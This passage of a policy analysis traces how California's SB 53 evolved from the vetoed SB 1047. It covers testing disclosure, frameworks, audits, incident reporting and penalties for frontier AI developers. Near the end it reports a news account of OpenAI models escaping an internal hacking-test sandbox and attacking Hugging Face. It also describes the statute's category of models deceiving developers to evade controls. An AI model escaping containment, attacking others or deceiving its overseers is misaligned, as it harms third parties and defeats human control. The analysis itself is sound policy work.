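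However, the evidence had improved since the veto. In February 2025, OpenAI rated its models' risk as medium for mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous action. In April, it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the company's early-warning level for cyberattacks. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. A company in that position would have had trouble making the determination that Wiener first asked for, although Anthropic was applying its own threshold, not the bill's.

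All of these findings came from companies' own publications, which suggests that voluntary disclosure was working to some extent, but outsiders saw only what each company chose to release. Bommasani and colleagues measured this gap with the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers. The developers averaged 47% for transparency about risks, 31% for transparency about measures to reduce them, and 15% for transparency about models' effects after release.

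The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties organization that commented on the draft, cited figures from the same index showing that companies had met an average of 37 of its 100 indicators in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024. So they had become more open without being forced to. The center did not expect this to last, because a company with a more capable model loses more by delaying its release and has more to hide about its dangers. It pointed to reports that Google was releasing models faster than the safety reports on them. In its own response to the draft, Anthropic argued for a legal duty on the simpler ground that no law required companies to have a safety policy or document their tests publicly, and so some did not. It favored a "light-touch" rule and did not mention liability for catastrophes, which it had wanted alongside disclosure the previous summer.

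Bommasani and colleagues drew much of their argument from other industries. In the 1950s, tobacco companies publicly stressed the uncertainty about smoking while their own research confirmed the harm. A 1998 settlement cost them more than $200 billion over its first 25 years. Oil companies also had private evidence of harm. A report that the American Petroleum Institute commissioned in 1968 linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps, and ExxonMobil's researchers later forecast warming fairly accurately, but the company contradicted those forecasts in public.

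Bommasani and colleagues drew a lesson about timing from the internet. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted each other. In 1988 a graduate student's runaway program got into 5–10% of all connected machines within a day, but the basic weaknesses remained because too much already depended on the design.

Some commenters objected that AI companies publish safety reports and invite outside testers, which tobacco companies did not. Bommasani and colleagues had said they were not accusing AI companies of the same motives. The comparison applies even without bad motives, as long as a company knows more than the public and has a financial reason to interpret its own results favorably.

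A more serious problem is that the tobacco case is weak evidence for disclosure. The first American regulation of cigarettes, in 1966, was itself a disclosure rule. It required a single line on the packet warning that smoking might be hazardous, and companies had lobbied to keep it that weak. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that transparency alone is insufficient, so their principle is "trust but verify". Under that principle, the state should use developers' expertise, since developers know their models best, but independent people should be able to check their claims.

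The expert report predicted that verified disclosure would set off a "race to the top". A company that skimped on safety would stand out, and a careful one could use its record to defend itself in court. This is plausible if customers, courts or regulators act on what companies disclose. If they don't, a company can disclose poor practices and continue them. Dario Amodei raised this concern in 2024 about laws that require only disclosure.

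### What they said about tests, evaluators and incidents

Bommasani and colleagues called transparency about pre-release testing "vital", whether the developer or an outsider ran the tests. They reasoned that the tests are early signs of how a model may affect society and that readers may take them as assurances of safety. For outside tests, they wanted the public to know how much time and access the evaluators had, whether the developer paid them, and whether it restricted what they could publish.

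They did not settle how much detail a developer should give about its tests. The Center for Democracy & Technology had asked for enough detail to let independent experts criticize and replicate the tests, and had warned that an overall rating such as "low" or "medium" was of little use. In the earlier hacking example, someone who reads only that the risk is "low" cannot tell that the testers left out the scanning program. The center's request went further than the vetoed bill, which had not required developers to publish their test records.

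The Constitution may limit how far such a law can go. Bommasani and colleagues noted that courts are more likely to uphold compulsory disclosures when the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the duty is not too burdensome. A count of successes in 20 runs fits that description well, and better than a developer's opinion that its model poses no unreasonable risk. A cautious drafter therefore has a reason to require the test results but not the developer's conclusion.

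On third-party evaluation, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy distinguished contractors whom a developer pays from outsiders with no such tie. It described the outsiders as essential because they number in the thousands, have more varied backgrounds, and are independent. The main obstacle it identified was that companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks losing access or being sued. The report supported a safe harbor, which would give good-faith researchers legal protection like that of outside cybersecurity testers. More than 350 researchers and advocates had called for one in March 2024. The report also called for a way to pass warnings between companies, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

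A safe harbor protects people who already have access to a model, but it does not give outsiders access before release, when test results could still change the decision. The center had criticized the draft for leaving out third-party assessment at that stage and suggested incentives for companies to allow it. The final version covers the disclosure of such assessments but includes no duty to permit them. Outsiders testing the public version of a model also have to work around its refusals, which seriously hinders the biological and hacking tests that SB 1047 was concerned with.

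The proposal on incidents was more detailed. Developers would have to report specified harms that occurred after release, while users could report voluntarily. The list of harms should start narrow, to avoid overwhelming officials with reports, and expand with experience. Agencies with relevant expertise would receive the reports and could often act under existing laws. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that compliance is sometimes low even where reporting is compulsory, as with reactions to vaccines, and that reviewing reports is expensive.

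The expert report suggested that a developer that did enough testing before release and published a summary might be exempt from mandatory incident reports. This is hard to reconcile with its other suggestions. The exemption would reward testing, but incident reports are useful because tests miss things. The spring 2024 versions of SB 1047 had a similar exemption, but they still required exempt developers to report safety incidents.

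### Size thresholds and safety standards

Bommasani and colleagues partly supported Newsom's main objection. They concluded that lawmakers should not rely on training compute alone, because efficient methods were lowering the compute needed for a given level of performance and developers were getting better results by using more compute while a model runs. They thought compute might work best as a first filter that takes little effort and finds developers who deserve a closer look, which is close to Wiener's defense of the threshold. They were also wary of thresholds based on ordinary measures of company size, since a small firm can build an influential model.

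The experts preferred thresholds based on measured risk, as Newsom had, but could not say which evaluations were trustworthy enough. They described current methods as "nascent and ad hoc". Test results also come only after training, too late for any duty that applies beforehand. The experts cited an earlier New York law on AI that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, so that many did nothing and were still in compliance. A law that regulated only models with dangerous test results would give developers a similar opportunity to decide whether they were covered, as the exemption in SB 1047 might have done.

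Bommasani and colleagues stated that they were arguing neither for nor against any particular legislation, and they did not reject safety standards that a model must meet. They wanted transparency partly because it would help governments decide whether further measures were necessary to bring risk down to an acceptable level. They did not propose a specific level or recommend a ban like SB 1047's on releasing unreasonably risky models.

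The expert report's examples of successful regulation are mostly standards that set out what companies must do, such as seat belt laws, building codes and pesticide rules. California's building code even specifies the height of a stair. But the report also says it took "significant trial and error" to get building codes right, and nobody had comparable experience with AI. Starting with transparency makes sense as a way to gain that experience, provided someone eventually uses the information to write the standards.

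Several of their recommendations already went beyond disclosure by developers. The safe harbor for researchers and whistleblower protection for employees would limit companies' power over both groups. Bommasani and colleagues noted that a company may break no law when it releases a model in breach of its own safety policy, so a whistleblower statute that covers only illegal acts would not protect an employee who reports the release. They suggested that lawmakers consider covering good-faith reports about a wider range of risks.

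The expert group also wanted incentives to make developers "follow through on stated safety practices". A legislature could do this by making a company's published safety policy legally binding, so that releasing a model in breach of it would be illegal. SB 53 imposes that duty on large developers. When Newsom signed it, the Office of the Governor of California (2025) said that the law built on the group's recommendations.

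## January to September 2025: how SB 53 was written

When Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, it stated the legislature's intent to create safeguards for frontier models but imposed no duties. The safeguards might draw on the findings of Newsom's expert group, which had not yet published its draft.

In February, Wiener added two of the less contentious parts of SB 1047 to SB 53. One was CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for academics and startups. The other protected whistleblowers at companies that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a model. Employees could report that their employer's activities posed a "critical risk", meaning a risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, or that the company had made false or misleading statements about how it managed such risks. The bill did not require developers to test their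 models or to disclose anything about testing.

The advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. They argued that a company's own researchers would probably be the first to know about a danger, and that broad confidentiality agreements could stop them from telling the government. Nobody had registered opposition when the first Senate committee took up the bill in March. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) records no vote against it in three Senate committees or on the Senate floor, where it passed 37–0 in May. The bill did not yet contain any of the provisions on testing.

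### The July text

Wiener added those provisions on 8 July, three weeks after the expert group's final report. A developer that had trained a model above the compute threshold would have to publish a safety and security protocol, a term he kept from SB 1047. According to the text reproduced in the July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the protocol had to describe "in specific detail" the developer's "testing procedures" for assessing catastrophic risks, and how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments. With each new model, the developer had to publish "the results of any risk assessment" carried out under the protocol. It also had to disclose how much time and access any outside testers had before release, whether they were independent, and what it had forbidden them to reveal.

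The bill did not specify which risk assessments a developer had to do. Committee staff wrote that developers had to explain "whether and how" they assessed catastrophic risks, so a developer that did very little could comply by saying so. Wiener publicized the bill's limits, ending one social media post about the amendments with the words "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

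The committee's staff noticed that a developer could describe a test at length without saying what result would concern it. Staff pointed out that Google and OpenAI already judged their models against capability thresholds, and on 16 July Wiener agreed to make developers publish their own thresholds. The protocol would also have to explain how the developer would tell that a model had reached a threshold, and what it would do then. The report on each model would have to explain why the evidence supported the stated results. The first time a model reached a threshold, the developer would have to tell the attorney general within 15 days.

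This restored part of what SB 1047 had lost in August 2024, when Wiener dropped the duty to state in advance which results would count as passing. In the earlier biology experiment, the developer would have had to publish its threshold and explain why 5 successes out of 20 with the model, compared with 2 without it, fell below that threshold. The developer would still have chosen the threshold, but a statistician reading the report could have seen that it was a bad one.

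### The audit clause

The same committee amendments added an independent audit. From 1 January 2030, a large developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to report on whether it had "substantially complied" with its own protocol, and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear for the auditor to tell. The auditor would have had access to all the material the developer produced to comply with the law, and would have needed staff with expertise in corporate compliance and the technical safety of models. The attorney general would have received a high-level summary.

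Staff compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. They also cited New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill that they described as requiring audits, and the expert report's support for outside evaluation. They chose 2030 because people commenting on the expert group's draft had warned that AI auditing was immature and lacked agreed standards. A four-year delay would give auditors time to build a business, and staff thought a legal requirement would help create a market for audits.

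The audit would not have covered the quality of the developer's tests. If a developer promised in its protocol to run hacking tests with a full set of tools, then ran 20 attempts without them, the auditor would have reported a violation. If the developer had promised only those 20 attempts, the auditor would have found that it complied. If it had promised "appropriate testing", the auditor would have reported that the promise was too vague to check. The power to report vagueness was the closest SB 53 came to outside review of a protocol's quality, and it was useful because nobody can show that a company has broken a vague promise.

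No draft of SB 53 let anyone outside a company decide whether its protocol was adequate. Staff wrote that they wanted an auditing industry capable of judging whether developers used appropriate methods, but they did not put that judgment into the clause. The final law mentions "adequacy" only in requiring a large developer to describe how it reviews its own safeguards before deciding to release a model. The law also includes a legislative finding that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the finding creates no duty. The state did not plan to hire people who could have judged the tests either. The Department of Justice estimated it needed eight new staff, a mix of attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries.

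The audit clause was in the bill's text of 17 July but had been removed by the text of 2 September. The floor analysis of the later version, from the California Legislature (2025), lists the committee's first five July additions in their original order and omits the sixth, the audit, without comment. On 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) put the audit's removal first in a list of 13 changes that had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The committee did not say whose concerns these were, and the main industry letter of July was written before the clause was added. Wiener said in November that he could not recall key details of the late changes, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*.

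The lack of technical standards does little to explain why this audit clause was removed. The best-known argument against AI audits is that the science of testing is immature. That was a good argument against the audits in SB 1047, which would have required an auditor to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care. It is weak against this clause, because checking whether a company ran the tests it promised mostly takes access to its records and someone who can read them.

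The 2 September text also added "comply with" to the duty to write, implement and publish a protocol, which made the duty to follow the protocol clearer. The same version dropped the only routine outside check on it.

### From "large developer" to "large frontier developer"

Wiener rewrote the bill again on 5 September. The safety and security protocol became the frontier AI framework, and the phrase "testing procedures" disappeared.

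| | 8 July | 17 July | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing in the published plan | Testing procedures, in specific detail | The same, plus capability thresholds | How the developer "approaches" defining and assessing thresholds |
| Whether outsiders could repeat the assessments | Developer must say | Developer must say | Not required |
| Results for each model | Results of any risk assessment | Results and the reasoning behind them | Summaries of assessments and results |
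| Outside testers | Time, access, independence and restrictions | The same | Extent of their involvement |
| First model to reach a threshold | No special report | Report to the attorney general | No special report |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Published | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Independent audit | None | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | Left blank | $10 million | $1 million |

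When the bill's term "large developer" became "large frontier developer", the companies and models it covered changed too. For example, a startup with $200 million in annual revenue and one model above the compute threshold would have been a large developer under both July versions, with every duty in the bill, because the committee had set the revenue threshold at $100 million. The 2 September text raised that threshold to $500 million, so the startup would have had no duties. Three days later, Wiener added a lower tier of "frontier developers" with no revenue threshold. The startup would then have had to publish basic facts about its model and report serious incidents, but still not publish anything about its tests.

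The new definition narrowed the bill for the largest companies. Until then, a large developer's protocol had to cover all its foundation models, including those below the compute threshold, or explain any omissions. The 5 September text covered only models above the threshold. One of Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 was that it did not cover smaller models, so Wiener's change moved the bill further from meeting that objection.

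### What companies and sponsors asked for

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, another technology trade group, opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it. In July, their coalition called the required disclosures "far too specific" and compared them to a bank publishing the positions of its security cameras. The comparison works for cybersecurity measures but much less well for tests, because an independent scientist learns a good deal from details that are of little use to a thief, such as that a developer made 20 attempts without tools.

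The coalition got much of what it wanted. It asked Wiener to replace the transparency report with companies' existing model cards (the documents they publish with a new model) and "a high-level summary of evaluations". The September text requires summaries and lets developers put them in a model card. The coalition wanted the ban on misleading statements to cover only intentional ones, and Wiener added an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It also objected to counting contractors as employees in the whistleblower rules, and suggested a separate term covering both groups. Wiener went further and removed contractors from the protections. Committee staff pointed out that this left external red-teamers and auditors without the bill's protection, although they are among the people most likely to know that a company has misdescribed a test.

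Wiener did not accept all of the coalition's requests. The coalition wanted the law to cover models according to their risk, regardless of the developer's size, though it did not explain how the state would identify the risky ones. It also wanted developers to have 60 days to correct violations, and an explicit statement that they had no duties for models that others had substantially modified. In September it thanked Wiener for the improvements but complained about a possible $1 million fine for a paperwork error, and it did not change its position.

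Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, saying the publication duties would expose weaknesses to attackers and burden startups. In its letter, it also criticized a $100 million compute-cost threshold that Wiener had already replaced. Industry groups had similarly kept criticizing deleted parts of SB 1047 the year before.

Anthropic supported the bill. It told the committee that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and would stop competition from pushing them to disclose less. It preferred federal rules but did not want to wait for them. Anthropic also contrasted the bill with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". This was a harsh description of SB 1047, because its final version let developers choose their own tests. Amodei had also said that SB 1047 would probably do more good than harm.

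The legislature's analyses list neither OpenAI nor Meta as a supporter or opponent. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that OpenAI had complained about regulation "stifling innovation", and argues that the complaint looked weaker once the bill had dropped its audit requirement and applied mainly to the biggest companies.

The sponsors wanted companies to publish and follow safety protocols, report test results and serious incidents, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. In its letter, Secure AI Project called the requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing" and did not ask for an audit. That idea came from the committee, whose chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had two other bills that year involving AI audits. The sponsors continued to support SB 53 after the audit was removed.

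### The votes and the signature

The Assembly sent the rewritten bill back to Bauer-Kahan's committee on 8 September, according to the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025). In its analysis for a hearing three days later, the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

The final votes on SB 53 were 59–7 in the Assembly and 29–8 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's copy of the legislative record. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses gives the Assembly vote as 45–7 but notes that the roll call was not available, so that figure is probably an early count. SB 53 did much better in the Assembly than SB 1047, which had passed 48–16. The Senate vote was almost the same as SB 1047's 30–9, even though the duties had been heavily weakened.

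Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), addressed to the Senate, he wrote that it would establish state oversight of the "use, assessment, and governance" of advanced AI. "Oversight" overstates the state's role in assessment, since under the law it mostly receives summaries. He also said the bill would help California monitor and respond to critical safety incidents, which describes the state's role more accurately. The announcement from the Office of the Governor of California emphasized penalties, whistleblowers and yearly recommendations for updating the law.

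### Why the bill relied on disclosure

Leading companies already published documents like the ones SB 53 requires, and this clearly influenced the bill's wording. Staff took the idea of thresholds from Google's and OpenAI's reports, and the enacted findings describe published frameworks as an "industry best practice" that not every developer follows well enough. Existing practice also helps explain Anthropic's support, since the law would require few changes from Anthropic and would bind its competitors. But companies had also promised before 2024 to test their models, and Wiener had used those promises to defend SB 1047. Existing practice therefore made a disclosure law easy to write but does not explain why he gave up on a safety standard.

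Most of what Wiener added in July follows the expert report's recommendations, including the details about outside testers and the combination of compulsory and voluntary incident reports. The report does not explain the September cuts, several of which went against its recommendations. In July, the committee's staff wrote that the bill incorporated "major provisions and recommendations" from the report and took a "light-touch" approach. In September, after the cuts, they wrote that it incorporated "some" of the recommendations and called the approach "very light-touch".

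Wiener most likely left out SB 1047's duty of care, its ban on unreasonably risky releases and its audits because he feared another veto. Both houses had passed SB 1047 with those provisions, so Newsom was the obstacle. Yet Wiener did little to address Newsom's written objections. SB 53 still relies on training compute, and its revenue test added another measure of size. Wiener gave up the provisions that industry had fought hardest, which suggests he thought Newsom cared more about industry's opposition than about the reasons in the veto message.

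The September cuts also fit this reading. They did not win over the Chamber of Commerce or its allies, but they left those groups with less to complain about to the governor. Neither Wiener nor Newsom has confirmed this in the legislative record, so it remains an inference. The expert report that followed the veto also made the bill harder for Newsom to reject, because the bill was based on his own experts' advice. Transformer made that argument for signing while the bill was still in the legislature.

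## What SB 53 requires developers to say about testing

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to write down how they deal with catastrophic risk, follow what they wrote, and publish summaries of what they found. It does not require any particular test.

Those documents must address catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident of the size described earlier. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

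The cyberattack part of the definition probably excludes attacks that humans oversee, such as one in which criminals direct a model step by step to shut down a hospital network. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave people precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure. If a large developer tests how much its model helps human hackers, SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of that test only if it has chosen to cover such tests in its framework, even if the model helps a great deal.

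### The framework

A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. In AGORA's copy of the enacted text, the framework has to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects. Six of them bear on testing:

- defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
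- applying safeguards based on the results of those assessments;
- reviewing the assessments, and whether the safeguards are adequate, when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- assessing and managing the risks of its own internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report.

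The other four are outside standards and best practices, security for unreleased model weights, responses to incidents, and internal governance.

How much SB 53 requires depends largely on the word "approaches", which the online explainer *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* puts in quotation marks in its opening summary. A company that uses no outside testers can apparently comply by saying so. It is less clear whether a company has to publish its actual thresholds. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told legislators that the framework would include "the capability thresholds the developer will use", but the statute requires a company to describe only how it approaches defining them. A company that wrote that its experts judge each model case by case might satisfy the words of the statute, even though legislators thought they were voting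 to require the thresholds themselves.

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past the compute threshold, so a large frontier developer needs a framework by then. But it can use one framework for all its models, and it doesn't have to write anything about a new model before training it. SB 1047 would have required a protocol for each covered model.

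The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The statute leaves open which version binds the company before publication. For example, a developer might drop a promised test on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the change three weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the company had to comply with the framework on its website, which still included the test on Tuesday. That seems the better reading, because the alternative would leave the duty to comply with almost no effect.

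### The transparency report

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A smaller frontier developer's report must include the developer's web address and a way to contact the developer, along with the model's release date, supported languages and kinds of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of this concerns testing, and most of it would be on the product page anyway.

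Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow the framework. The statute puts these items in a separate paragraph that applies only to large developers. Two guides to the law, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025), do not clearly distinguish these duties from those of other developers.

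The statute does not define "summary." In the earlier hacking example, the developer could probably comply by stating that the model completed none of the company's intrusion tasks, without disclosing the number of attempts or that the testers gave the model no scanning program. Under the law, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practices in these disclosures.

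SB 53 doesn't require a developer to keep its detailed test results, which SB 1047 would have required. The developer has to keep only the information it redacts from a published document.

The redaction rule is sensible. A developer may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted information for five years. But the rule has little effect on the reporting of test results, because a developer that only has to publish a summary can leave out an awkward detail without redacting anything.

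Under SB 53, a developer releases a model when it makes the model available to a third party. Giving outsiders access mainly so they can evaluate the model doesn't count, so outside testing can come before the report. Internal use doesn't count either, however extensive, so a company could run its most capable model internally for a year without publishing a report on it.

### Reports that only the state sees

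SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. Committee staff thought these summaries were particularly important because the most serious risks might emerge well before a model's release.

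The word "any" weakens the duty, since a company that has done no assessment has nothing to send. It would be in violation only if it had promised such assessments in its framework. The statute requires the office to restrict who can read the summaries and exempts them from public records law, but it does not require the office to evaluate them.

All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: someone steals or tampers with a model's weights and a person dies or is injured, a catastrophic risk materializes, or a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get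 around controls or monitoring, which must be reported even if nobody is hurt. The deception has to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it happened in a test designed to bring out that behavior.

*How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, from the public broadcaster KQED, leaves out the provision on deception. It explains why OpenAI did not have to report an incident in July 2026, when its models escaped from an internal hacking test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. KQED points to the exception for tests, but OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking, which is not obviously the same as designing it to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI may still have had no duty to report, because the state would have to show that the models deceived OpenAI, not just that they broke through its defenses.

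SB 1047 would have left less room for dispute. It defined a safety incident to include the critical failure of a developer's technical controls if the failure demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The developer would have had 72 hours to report the incident.

### What a violation costs

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about the catastrophic risks of its models or how it manages those risks. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it is following its framework. Both rules exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

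A large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident, or does not follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine.

SB 53's penalty section covers only large developers. A smaller developer that lies about its model's dangers or hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it. The state would have to use another statute, such as California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the attorney general sue over business practices that break other laws. The state can use that law against large companies too. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026 after the Hugging Face attack, cites unfair competition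 and nuisance law in its caption, but not SB 53.

Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) argues that a $1 million penalty may be trivial for these companies. For the smallest company that counts as large, it is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The paper also points out that injured people cannot sue under the statute and must depend on an office with hundreds of other priorities. Repeated violations could raise the total, but the statute doesn't explain how to count them. Skipping a promised test on ten models is presumably ten violations, but it is harder to know how to count a single safeguard that was missing for ten weeks.

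SB 53 is tougher in one respect than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, which allowed fines only after harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, a company that skips safety tests it promised in its framework can be fined up to $1 million, even if the model it releases is harmless.

The attorney general still has to learn that a violation occurred. The law protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation. Because breaking the framework is now a violation, a tester who knows that the company skipped a promised test can report it with legal protection. This closes a gap that Newsom's expert group had identified. If an employee shows that a report contributed to retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Other employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower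 law.

### What the law leaves out

SB 53 does not require any specific test, set a level of confidence that developers must reach, ban the release of dangerous models or require an audit. A large developer could conclude that its model helps amateurs build biological weapons, publish a summary of that conclusion and release the model anyway, unless its framework rules this out. The act leaves ordinary negligence law in place, however, and the developer's own report would be powerful evidence against it after an attack.

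The table compares SB 53 with the first and last versions of SB 1047, both published by the California Legislature.

| | SB 1047, February 2024 | SB 1047, enrolled | SB 53, enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test content | Developer names tests and passing results in advance, including tests with fine-tuning by outside experts | Developer chooses a procedure that covers modified versions, and records tests in enough detail for others to repeat them | No required test; large developer describes its approach and summarizes any assessments |
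| Standard | Reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety | Reasonable care in testing; no release at unreasonable risk | Whatever the developer commits to in its framework; no false statements |
| Timing | Protocol before training, tests after it, certificate up to 30 days after release | Protocol before training, assessment before release or internal use | Framework by the start of training, report by release, regular summaries on internal use |
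| Checker | Frontier Model Division receives certificates but does not approve them | Outside auditor every year; attorney general can demand unredacted protocols and audit reports | No routine check; public reads the summaries |
| Sanction | Fines up to 10% of development cost, then 30%; perjury for a knowingly false certificate before training | Fines up to 10% of computing cost, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat; court orders | Fines up to $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm |

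SB 53 lets each company write its own framework but requires the company to comply with it, which is a mandate about how the company operates. Davis Wright Tremaine instead describes the change from SB 1047 as an attempt to reach similar goals through transparency and reporting, without direct mandates about operations.

### The biology test under SB 53

Suppose a large developer runs the earlier experiment, in which 5 of 20 volunteers with the model wrote a workable plan for producing a pathogen, compared with 2 of 20 without it. The developer has written in its framework that it will treat a model as dangerous if the model causes a statistically significant increase in amateurs' success. This is a bad threshold for groups so small, but the statute doesn't prohibit it.

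The developer's transparency report must summarize the experiment and its result. The developer might write only that a controlled study found no statistically significant increase in novices' ability to plan a biological attack. That summary would be true but would omit the group sizes, both counts, and the fact that the data are consistent with a rise of 38 percentage points. The developer must also summarize how much outsiders were involved, which would include the experts who fine-tuned the model.

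Most readers would take that sentence to mean the model gave little help, which the experiment does not show. The attorney general could argue that the sentence is misleading, particularly if the company's own statisticians had warned that the study was too small. The company would answer that it reported the result in good faith and in ordinary scientific language, and it would probably win. It would be in much more trouble if it had written that the study proved the model does not help novices.

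The public would see the summary, and nobody outside the company would automatically see the rest. The Office of Emergency Services would probably receive nothing, because the experiment concerns misuse by customers rather than the company's own use of the model. The attorney general could subpoena the results but would first need a reason to look.

The developer may release the model, since the result did not meet its threshold. If the developer had promised in its framework to add safeguards whenever it could not rule out a large increase, the same result would require safeguards, and releasing the model without them would be a violation. Anthropic applied roughly this kind of rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A company that puts such a promise in its framework holds itself to something close to SB 1047's original standard, and the state can fine it for falling short.

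A startup with less than $500 million in revenue could release the same model without running the experiment, and even if it ran the experiment, it would not have to disclose it.

The June 2024 text of SB 1047 might have excused a weapons plan that a model had assembled from 30 published papers. SB 53 handles this case better because it excludes information only if people can already find it "in a substantially similar form" without using a foundation model, and 30 scattered papers are not a workable plan.

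### Whether the law rewards vague promises

A company that promises to recruit 400 volunteers breaks its framework if it recruits only 300, but it could recruit 40 with little risk if it had promised only "appropriate testing." A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to promise as little as possible. Wiener's SB 1047 addressed this problem, from the Legislature's February 2024 text onward, by requiring protocols that an outsider could check, but SB 53 has no such clause.

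Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made the strongest version of this objection in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, published in November 2025. It argued that the law does not stop a company from announcing that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. Committee staff had interpreted the bill similarly.

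Under SB 53, a page announcing that a company does nothing probably isn't a framework. The law defines a framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and such a page contains no protocols. The attorney general can seek a fine from a company that fails to publish a "compliant document". A page of generalities about careful evaluation by experts probably does count as a framework, and companies publishing pages like that is the more likely problem.

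If a $1 million fine is too small to make a company run a test, it is also too small to make the company delete a promise or word it vaguely. But a company has other reasons to avoid an official finding that it broke its own safety rules, such as bad publicity and lawsuits under other laws.

Companies that already had detailed frameworks when the law took effect can still weaken them, as Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out, but they must publish and justify any material change. KQED reported in July 2026 that the Future of Life Institute had found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakening or abandoning promises to pause development if their models approached certain dangers. This is consistent with the objection, but competition would have given these companies a motive to weaken their promises even without SB 53. A new company can start with a vague framework and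 never has to explain why.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes an early dispute over the wording of OpenAI's framework. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no definitive way to measure that ability, so it relied on proxy tests and its experts' judgment to conclude that the model lacked it.

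So OpenAI could defend itself by pointing to an unclear sentence and an immature test. But the Midas Project could complain only because OpenAI had named a risk level and attached specific safeguards to it. A promise of "suitable safeguards" would have left little to argue about.

The objection is right that companies have an incentive to write vaguely, though it probably overstates the effect on those whose detailed frameworks are already public. The legislature could help with a modest amendment directing courts to interpret ambiguous frameworks against the companies that wrote them, as courts often do with contracts. Companies would then gain less from unclear wording, and the state still wouldn't have to decide what a good test looks like.

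### Disclosure as evidence for later standards

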